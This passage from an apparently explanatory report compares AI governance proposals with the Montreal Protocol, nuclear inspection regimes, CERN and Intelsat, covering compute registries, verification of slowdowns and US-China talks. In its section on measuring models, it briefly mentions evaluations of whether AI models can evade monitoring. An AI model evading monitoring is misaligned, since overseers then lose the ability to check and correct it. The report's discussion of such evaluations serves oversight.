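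The Montreal Protocol dealt with the starting problem by taking effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. In the example, a treaty that starts with two-thirds of all countries is already past the tipping point. The IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, cautions that a minimum membership does not deter free-riding by itself, because treaties usually end up with more members than the minimum and any one of them could leave without ending the treaty. A minimum can still help countries coordinate, and the protocol's trade ban deterred free-riding.

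The trade ban was less of a threat to countries that could make CFCs for a large home market. China and India stayed out at first and asked for financial help. Richer countries agreed to create the fund in 1990, and China joined the protocol in 1991, followed by India in 1992. The ban and the fund gave countries different reasons to join, and neither alone would probably have brought in every country.

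### What the treaty has achieved

By 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the fund, which had approved $4.49 billion in spending and paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. By June 2026 the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. These projects phased out production and consumption equivalent to 510,094 tonnes of CFC-11. That is about $8,800 of approved spending per tonne, or somewhat less excluding money for gases that don't harm ozone.

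The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances worldwide. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFC-11 stays in the air for about half a century and old foam and equipment still leak. The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

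Some of the substitutes, called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate, in some cases more than ten thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the parties agreed to reduce HFCs too. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment by November 2026, although its ban on trade with countries outside the amendment does not begin until 2033.

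In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Of the $695 million, $360 million is new. The treaty's experts had estimated the need at $1.23 to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package "adequate", which is hard to reconcile with that estimate unless countries phase out the gases more slowly or more cheaply than the experts assumed.

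### Was restraint simply cheap?

A sceptic could say that the treaty's design hardly mattered because giving up CFCs cost so little, and the American figures support this. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Making the same cuts alone would have cost the United States the same amount and still brought it benefits of $1,373 billion, 65 times the cost. These estimates run to 2165 and depend heavily on the value placed on future lives, but even a large error would leave the benefits well above the cost. The United States therefore faced no tragedy of the commons, since it would gain by acting whatever other countries did.

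But the United States stood to gain far more if other countries acted too. About 62 percent of its expected benefit depended on cuts elsewhere, which is a good reason to pay into a fund. The American figures don't explain why poorer countries joined, because those countries had less money to spend on substitutes and, in many cases, populations at lower risk of skin cancer.

The chemical industry also had something to gain. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. It had cut back research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it supported an international limit and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if the market justified the investment. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs were freely available.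 A limit on every producer created a market for them, and DuPont was well placed to supply it.

Cutting ozone-depleting chemicals was cheap partly because companies expected the treaty to last. The low cost explains why the United States and DuPont were willing to lead, but the trade measures and the fund better explain why nearly every other country followed.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited richer countries' greenhouse gases, had neither advantage. William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated its cost to the United States at $325 billion and the benefit at $12 billion. It also had no trade penalty for countries that stayed out. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, credits Montreal with "credible sanctions" and points out that it did more than Kyoto to limit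 greenhouse gases, since CFCs also warm the climate. A trade penalty might have kept more countries in Kyoto, but with costs that high, they might equally have refused to agree to one.

### Secret production of CFC-11

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 for ordinary uses, and reported production was close to zero. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Leaks from old refrigerators could not explain the increase, so someone was probably making the gas again.

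The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan, combined with wind models, to trace 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese authorities stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants. By 2019 emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes a year lower than in 2014–17, and global emissions were back near their 2008–12 average.

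Scientists found the violation by measuring the air after the treaty's reporting system missed it. This took them about six years, and they were lucky that two stations stood downwind. The source of the remaining increase is still unclear because large parts of the world have no suitable station. In 2026 the Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects, but in November the parties could not agree on how to run new stations in host countries.

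The parties already face a similar problem with HFC-23, an especially strong greenhouse gas. The air contains more of it than countries' reports can account for. At the same November meeting, the parties encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asked for more research.

### What could play the same parts in AI

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the Montreal Protocol as a model for AI and credits its success to clear scientific agreement about the danger, alternative technologies, and financial help for countries that would otherwise lose out. It also warns that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate effects on competition. The need for scientific agreement is perhaps less discouraging than it looks, since governments signed the protocol in 1987 while the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still in dispute, but the other two conditions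 are harder to meet.

Several writers have proposed an AI counterpart to the trade ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues in which countries would be certified for how they regulate AI, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) compares such import limits to the way states refuse flights from countries not certified by the UN's aviation agency.

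A ban like this would put most pressure on countries whose AI companies need foreign customers. It would put less pressure on a country with a huge home market, as China and India showed in the case of CFCs, or one that wants AI for its armed forces. If the country with the best models stayed out, the ban might hurt members more than it hurt that country. Enforcement would also be difficult, because customs officers could not recognise a circuit board cleaned with CFCs and would be no better able to recognise a car designed using an uncertified model.

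*International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests giving members access to AI technology or computing resources as a counterpart to the fund. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which cites Barrett, notes that agreements often offer states clear benefits for joining or staying. Access would appeal most to countries that have little advanced AI. The Multilateral Fund could concentrate on poorer countries because richer ones already wanted to give up CFCs. In AI, however, restraint by the leading developers matters most, and they already have the technology that such a scheme would offer.

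The comparison with AI is weakest on substitutes. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to bring the development of the most advanced AI under one international body, cites the switch from CFCs to "safer" HFCs as a precedent. The proposal would leave most current AI development alone, so customers could keep using less advanced systems. But a company that has to use a weaker model may lose business to one that doesn't, while the owner of a refrigerator doesn't care which gas is inside it. DuPont could also expect to earn money from the replacement. An AI company would have a similar reason to support a limit only if it could sell something safer that customers valued about as much, and a substitute can bring dangers of its own, as HFCs did.

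*Governing dual-use technologies* points out that any AI agreement would also have to keep up with technical breakthroughs. The Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening limits is unusually quick for a treaty, but it still takes at least a year, because the parties need six months' notice of a proposal and a decision normally takes effect six months after they are notified of it. In Gan's model of racing labs, the whole takeoff lasts 18 months.

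## Nuclear energy: from proposed world ownership to inspection

Companies could replace CFCs with other gases, but nobody could separate nuclear energy from its military use. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and reactors produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs too. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its government proposed that an international authority own the plants that could be used to make weapons. That plan failed, and countries later agreed to admit inspectors to plants they ran themselves. Proposals for governing AI have borrowed from both approaches.

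### The case against inspection

Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, led a committee on controlling atomic energy. Its expert advisers worked under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, and included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their report, published that March, became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

The advisers thought a ban on the bomb would fail if each country ran its own nuclear plants and inspectors checked them. An enrichment plant would be legal or illegal depending on what its owner meant to do with the uranium, which inspectors couldn't see. The inspectors would also know less than the engineers they were watching, because few good scientists would want a job that was only policing. Each country would build plants that brought it as close to a bomb as the rules allowed, in case its rivals were doing the same.

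The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. It would also research weapons itself, to understand how others might cheat. Countries could still use radioactive isotopes and less dangerous reactors under licence. The authority's monopoly would make inspection much easier, because anyone else who mined uranium or built an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries. A government that seized the ones on its own soil would gain no great lead, and the seizure would warn everyone else.

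### Vetoes, punishment and who disarms first

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the UN and regarded the veto as its main protection. Acheson thought the addition was a mistake because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war regardless of the voting rules.

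The two sides also disagreed about whether disarmament or controls should come first. Under the American plan, controls would come into force in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have to let foreigners survey its uranium while the United States was still armed. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and negotiate controls separately. The United States would then have given up its weapons before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

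Rivals can sometimes solve this problem by disarming in small steps, so that neither loses much if the other stops. That was difficult in 1946, because the United States had only about nine bombs and even one was a great advantage over none. The Americans also couldn't give up their knowledge of how to make more. A slowdown in AI would be easier to divide into small steps, since two countries could each move a few percent of their compute from research to other uses every month.

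On 30 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The approval had little effect without Soviet consent. Soviet scientists had started their first reactor five days before the vote, and in 1949 they tested a bomb. A plan without Baruch's additions might have failed too, because Stalin had made a Soviet bomb a top priority and might have refused any terms that delayed it.

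### Peaceful technology in exchange for restraint

In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan, under which countries with nuclear technology would share it for peaceful purposes and an international agency would check that nobody diverted it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, made inspection part of a wider bargain. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance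 that their neighbours weren't building bombs. Any member can leave with three months' notice.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report had rejected roughly this system, in which countries own the dangerous plants and a treaty separates lawful plants from unlawful ones partly by their purpose. Sharing technology could also backfire. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls.

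### Fewer bombs than expected

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003, and is the only country to have built a bomb after promising under the treaty not to. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991.

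The treaty is only one reason most countries have not built nuclear weapons. Many never wanted them, and others relied on American protection. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes, and it might have done so without a treaty. But the treaty made restraint easier by giving each country a way to show its neighbours that it was complying.

Inspectors often missed secret work, because for decades they mainly checked the plants and materials that governments had declared.

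| Country | What it hid | How others found out |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A large enrichment programme | Inspections after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War |
| North Korea | Plutonium it had separated | IAEA analysis of samples in 1992 |
| Iran | An enrichment plant at Natanz | An exiled opposition group in 2002 |
| Libya | Equipment for enriching uranium | Western intelligence, and Libya's own admission in 2003 |
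| Syria | A reactor, according to the IAEA's later assessment | Israeli intelligence, before Israel bombed the site in 2007 |

After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites and lets them look for traces of undeclared work. Most countries have accepted it, but it is voluntary. Even declared plants are hard to check exactly. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as about enough for a bomb. A large plant can separate 8,000 kilograms a year, so a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs.

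North Korea shows that detecting a violation may not be enough to stop it. The inspectors found that its figures were inconsistent, and the country refused them access to two sites. About ten years later it announced that it was leaving the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, but a permanent member can veto any punishment, as Baruch had feared.

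### An inspection agency and a chips agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) adapts both nuclear institutions to AI. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier models, check that developers followed them, and help members use AI for peaceful purposes. It would grow out of the government institutes that already test models, then add remote monitoring and, finally, visits to data centres. The IAEA took a similar path, as its model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s.

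Like the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, a separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to cooperate by putting those that stayed out at a disadvantage. The NPT restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to countries outside IAEA safeguards. Similarly, members of the chips agreement would refuse to sell large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by meeting the standards.

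Chips are a better reward than nuclear technology in one way. A country that receives a reactor can keep it after breaking its promises, but an AI company needs new chips every few years to stay competitive. Chip suppliers are also easier to organise. Belfield reports that many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or friendly countries, whereas each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

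However, the NPT is a poor model for restraining the leaders. It stopped most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of them. A chips agreement could likewise keep advanced models from spreading while the leading developers raced. Belfield expects the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, and accepts that others may find this unfair, as many found the NPT.

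The Soviet–American arms agreements of the early 1970s are a closer parallel to a limit on the leaders in AI. The Soviet Union objected to inspectors on its territory, so each side counted the other's missiles with its own satellites and other means. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but their images can't show whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

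### Inspecting private companies

In 1946 the American government owned the country's enrichment plants, so world ownership would not have meant taking them from shareholders. Private companies own most of the leading AI models and data centres, and world ownership would require governments to buy out these companies or force them to sell. Inspection is therefore the more realistic starting point for AI.

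Companies may resist inspections to protect their trade secrets, as American drug companies did in the 1990s when they lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Belfield suggests that inspectors visit only the largest data centres and check a random selection of chips for tampering, without seeing what the chips compute.

Private ownership can also make inspection easier. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators in, which no government would do at a weapons laboratory. But the companies invited those evaluators. An international agency would need governments' consent, and governments will be less willing to give it the more they see AI as a weapon.

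### Can anyone count compute?

Belfield would start with a registry of advanced chips, each with its own identity number. Reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to begin. Auditors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1 percent of the registered chips are missing, an auditor who tries to locate 300 chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing, whether the registry lists a hundred thousand chips or ten million.

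A chip could also help prove its location. A server sends it a coded challenge and times the answer. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Neither method finds unregistered chips, just as inspectors in Iraq missed nuclear facilities that hadn't been declared. A country that makes its own advanced chips could choose not to register some of them.

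Inspectors who know where the chips are would still need to find out what they are being used for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every task their chips perform and disclose how much compute goes to making models more capable. In their example, a company that slows down reduces that share from 66 to 20 percent. They don't think basic logs could verify such a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel research as something else. They estimate that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

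Whether that is good enough depends on how strict the limit is. Suppose a company could hide research that uses 6 percent of its compute. In Gan's model, a company with an official limit of 20 percent would finish about a month and a half early by secretly using 26 percent. If the limit were 7.7 percent, which delays arrival by a year, the same cheating would gain it four months. A moderate slowdown is therefore easier to verify than a near halt.

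### When better methods replace chips

Uranium is also easier for inspectors to work with than compute, because the amount needed for a bomb changes little while the compute needed for a given AI model keeps falling. Belfield assumes that more compute will continue to drive much of the progress in AI, and concedes that the proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms made compute less important.

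On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), challenged that assumption in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, although compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations. When Belfield wrote in 2024, 10^26 was the usual threshold for extra scrutiny.

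Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said that a threshold of 10^26 operations alone would miss some capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that the company has recommended 10^25 since June. A lower threshold helps only for a time. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. That would be like the uranium needed for a bomb falling from 25 kilograms to less than 3.

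Smaller training runs are also easier to hide. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months if they worked at 40 percent of their rated speed. A run of 10^25 would need about 3,200 chips, which draw 4 or 5 megawatts with their cooling. Belfield expected the largest runs of 2030 to use 5 gigawatts, a thousand times as much. Old chips would stay dangerous for longer, because better methods would let them train models that once required newer chips, so cutting off a country's chip supply would have less effect.

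On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Some of those agreements would let developers publish their algorithms, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every data centre large enough to use them. Publication is beneficial in Gan's model because it stops labs from keeping a lead, but it would also help a secret project. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the relevant figure is the compute needed for the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's figure covers most of its models, and its strongest ones may have used more. Nesov guessed that matching Claude Fable 5.0, one of those models, would take about 10^26 operations even with the latest methods.

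Compute still matters for the speed of research, because developers need chips to test new algorithms and to run the AI agents that help invent them. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that served customers, but a company that could advance on clever ideas alone would have little reason to increase its spending so fast. A limit on a known lab's total research compute would therefore still slow it down, even if a threshold for single training runs missed its best models, though hidden projects are the greater problem.

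Regulators could try to measure the models themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed shared limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. This measure reflects progress from better algorithms. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding four years.

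But loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in later training. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more later training, which may bring its own dangers. Anthropic would instead combine tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators inside the labs would take part. These measures track the danger more directly than a count of chips does, but they require far more access, which a rival government is much less likely to grant.

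### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Any limit on the leading developers would eventually need China's agreement as well as America's. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*), but their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). As of mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

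The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this will work. An inspector would find the agreement hard to verify, since a military system can look the same whether or not a person approves its decisions. None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI.

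Disagreement over who concedes first could again be an obstacle. American officials want to keep their country's lead, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China would probably want those limits eased before it let inspectors into its data centres, while the United States would want the inspections first. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for a system centred on the United Nations and argues that export controls have failed to stop the spread of AI.

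Belfield's agreement would let China earn access to better chips, which the present controls do not. That offer may be losing its value. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip China can buy under licence, as they tried to build their own. He thinks they are probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States can still offer better chips in exchange for inspections, but China will need them less as its own chips improve. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

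## Joint projects: CERN, Intelsat and an international AI lab

In 1946 governments could not agree to own nuclear plants together, but they have since jointly built a physics laboratory, CERN, and a satellite network, Intelsat. Both have become models for international pooling in AI, in which several states would put money, compute, data or staff into one project and govern it together. Such a project would make rivals partners, instead of having an agency inspect their separate work.

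### CERN: equal votes and published results

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, they wanted to do basic research on a scale no single country could afford. CERN had 25 member states in 2025. Together they contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs ($1.5 billion) a year, in proportion to national income, and Germany pays about a fifth of the total. Each country has one vote on the governing council, however much it pays. Most decisions need only a simple majority, but members usually seek near-unanimity.

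CERN's founding treaty bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public, so a country could stay out, save the money and still read the papers. But members also vote on which machines to build, their scientists can hold staff posts and their companies can compete for contracts. Because members pool their money, a country that pays 2 percent of the budget gives its physicists the use of machines fifty times as expensive as it could buy alone with the same money.

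Sharing a machine can be valuable enough that non-members help pay for it. After Congress cancelled an unfinished American collider in 1993, the United States, which is not a member of CERN, contributed $531 million to CERN's Large Hadron Collider and its detectors.

This arrangement suits knowledge that nobody can sell and few people could misuse. CERN produced one invention of enormous commercial value, the World Wide Web, but gave it away in 1993, and companies elsewhere made fortunes from it. An AI lab's main product would be valuable to customers, armies and thieves as soon as it was finished, so its members would find it much harder to agree to publish everything.

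### Intelsat: votes in proportion to use

Intelsat was an international organisation that owned satellites and sold their use for telephone calls and television. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recounts its history. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964. It launched its first satellite in 1965, and by 1969 its network reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

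Each Intelsat member's investment and votes depended on how much it used the system, which the founders first estimated from telephone traffic. The United States made the most international calls, so it started with 60.1 percent of the votes. Its share could not drop below 50.5 percent, however many countries joined. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent on top of the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so the Americans needed at least one European vote. If members still disagreed about a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent, and Europe could no longer block the decision by itself. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

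Tying investment to use also gave members less reason to argue about prices. Suppose a member makes a share s of all calls and owns the same share of the system. If Intelsat carries Q calls at a price p and its total costs are C, the member pays spQ for its calls and receives s(pQ − C) as its part of the profit. Its net cost is

spQ − s(pQ − C) = sC.

The price of calls did not affect how Intelsat's members split the costs. A member that made 5 percent of the calls bore 5 percent of the costs.

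A satellite network is a club good. Intelsat could refuse to carry the calls of a country that didn't pay, so free-riding was hardly possible. Besides getting the service, members earned a return on their capital and could use Intelsat's inventions for free. Their companies won contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

It is more surprising that the United States wanted partners. Comsat, the private company that Congress created to run the system, had raised $200 million and ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. European governments considered building a rival network but found that they lacked the technology. But the Americans wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a network they had imposed would have been poor propaganda. They also expected that if the government did nothing,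 the telephone company AT&T would build a system that served only rich countries. A global network also needed ground stations abroad, which other governments had to build or allow.

Intelsat had to charge the same price everywhere, which benefited poorer countries. A link to a country with few telephones costs more per call, so busy routes subsidised quiet ones. Suppose a call across the Atlantic costs 1 to carry, a call to a poor country costs 5, and there are nine Atlantic calls for every call to a poor country. A single price of 1.4 covers the total cost. A competitor that serves only the Atlantic can charge 1.2, take nine-tenths of the calls and leave Intelsat with the expensive ones.

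Competition from regional satellites in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s undermined the system by forcing Intelsat to cut its prices everywhere. After the Cold War ended, the richer members no longer saw much reason to support the organisation, and they privatised it in 2001. An AI project that charged everyone the same low price would face the same difficulty once its richest customers could buy a similar model elsewhere.

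American control had shrunk long before that. To get a quick agreement in 1964, the United States had promised to renegotiate later. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent, took management away from Comsat and made it easier for countries to set up regional systems.

### Catching up or merging

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he had long hoped that the world's best researchers would take the last steps towards AGI together, in an international institution like CERN. He added that this would need worldwide cooperation, which was hard to get at the time. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has also held up CERN as a model for AI, but she wants to pool Europe's resources so that it can become a leader in AI innovation.

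Hassabis wants to merge the leading labs, while von der Leyen wants to catch up with them. A project that catches up adds another competitor to the race. In Gan's model, a fourth lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent, whereas a single lab would have no competitors and would move at the pace a common rule would set. A project that stays well behind adds less danger, but its members do not get the frontier models they paid for.

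Most of the detailed plans aim to help countries catch up. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, worked out what von der Leyen's idea would require. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) added a plan for its governance. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), from an Oxford-led group, made a similar case for "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and some compute but not enough of either to keep up with the United States and China alone. It argues that unless these countries work together, they must choose between depending on foreign models and falling behind.

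*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) argues against a research consortium because it would have no incentive to make something people want to use. It proposes combining national labs and companies into one business, as European governments did with aircraft makers to compete with Boeing. A version of the idea in the Taipei Times (2025) would give the basic models away to everyone, making them a public good.

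One joint effort has already started. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) lets institutions in different countries train a shared model without handing over their data. Its chief science adviser, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, worries that politicians could switch off American models. He also said in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* that the West has no credible provider of open models left.

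Two proposals would merge the leading AI developers. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, suggests a single civilian project that companies and countries would join step by step. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", modeled on the satellite network and led by the United States. Its members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project.

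| Project | Members | Who can use the models | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | EU and neighbouring states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Members and companies; published weights where safe | A board of member states, advised by two expert boards |
| Blueprint for bridge powers | No fixed list | Members, probably under licence | Managers, overseen by member states |
| Airbus for AI | Ten named countries, with others welcome | Each country adapts and runs its own version | Managers of a joint company |
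| Project Tapestry | Universities, companies and non-profits | Each partner owns the version it adapts | Rules still under development |
| Brundage's civilian project | A growing group of companies and countries | Everyone, with weaker models more widely available | Governments and the public, with more approval for riskier steps |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founding states; others can buy in | Members, and cheap limited access for states that stop training frontier models | States vote by investment, with 52% for the United States |

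### What a place at the frontier costs

Juijn and colleagues estimated that their project would cost €31.5 billion over three years, with a range of €30–35 billion. Chips account for €13 billion, the connections between them for €5 billion, and buildings, cooling and power equipment for €6.5 billion. Salaries for 3,000 people, at an average of €500,000 a year, add €4.5 billion. Energy costs €1.5 billion and other operations €1 billion. They expected the budget to buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", enough to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

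The companies have since moved much further ahead. Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending this year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. At that rate, the four companies together spend more in a day than CERN's members contribute in a year, and the European project's entire three-year budget of about $36 billion would cover about 18 days of their spending.

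Much of this spending goes to serving customers, so a research project could manage with less. Abecassis and colleagues estimated that the most expensive training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the largest computing cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. They think middle powers don't have to match American spending and should instead bet on promising methods that need less compute. They point to France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek, which built models not far behind the frontier at lower cost.

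Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, is much less optimistic. He wrote in June, just after the American government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, which cut off foreign users as well. Leicht doubts that the project can count on a cheaper method, because an American company with more chips would probably find it first. He estimates that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years. Some $275–300 billion of that would pay for 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them, and $25 billion would buy roughly half of the middle powers' existing AI industry.

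Leicht admits that his figures are rough. Still, $125 billion a year is less than Meta alone plans to spend in 2026, and a large group of rich countries could borrow that much. Keeping them together would be harder. The United States could offer one member chips or data centres in return for leaving, so Leicht would make countries commit most of their money at the start, with no way to take it back. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join.

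Money also doesn't buy the methods for training a good model. If better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, as Kaplan says they have at Anthropic, a latecomer can train one on fewer chips, but only if it knows those algorithms. Abecassis and colleagues hope to bring researchers home. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include many who left for America, and it is unclear how many would return.

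Tan and colleagues would start with only four labs and build demand for existing open models before spending $2 billion to train a new one. Weak demand is an obstacle. They report that ChatGPT had about 80 percent of the world market for consumer chatbots in July 2025, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 percent even in France.

Project Tapestry is smaller still. In September 2026 it reported its first experiments, which connected sites in India, Australia and the United States. Each site trained on its own data and sent only the model's weights to the others, which merged them with their own. When the sites merged half as often, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power, so it finished first and took in only a couple of updates from its Australian partner. As a result, unequal partners learned less from each other. Training on local cultural material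 changed how a model answered surveys about values but not how it behaved in open conversation. The partners hope to try to build a frontier model from the summer of 2027, if they can find the compute, data and money.

### What the EU has paid for

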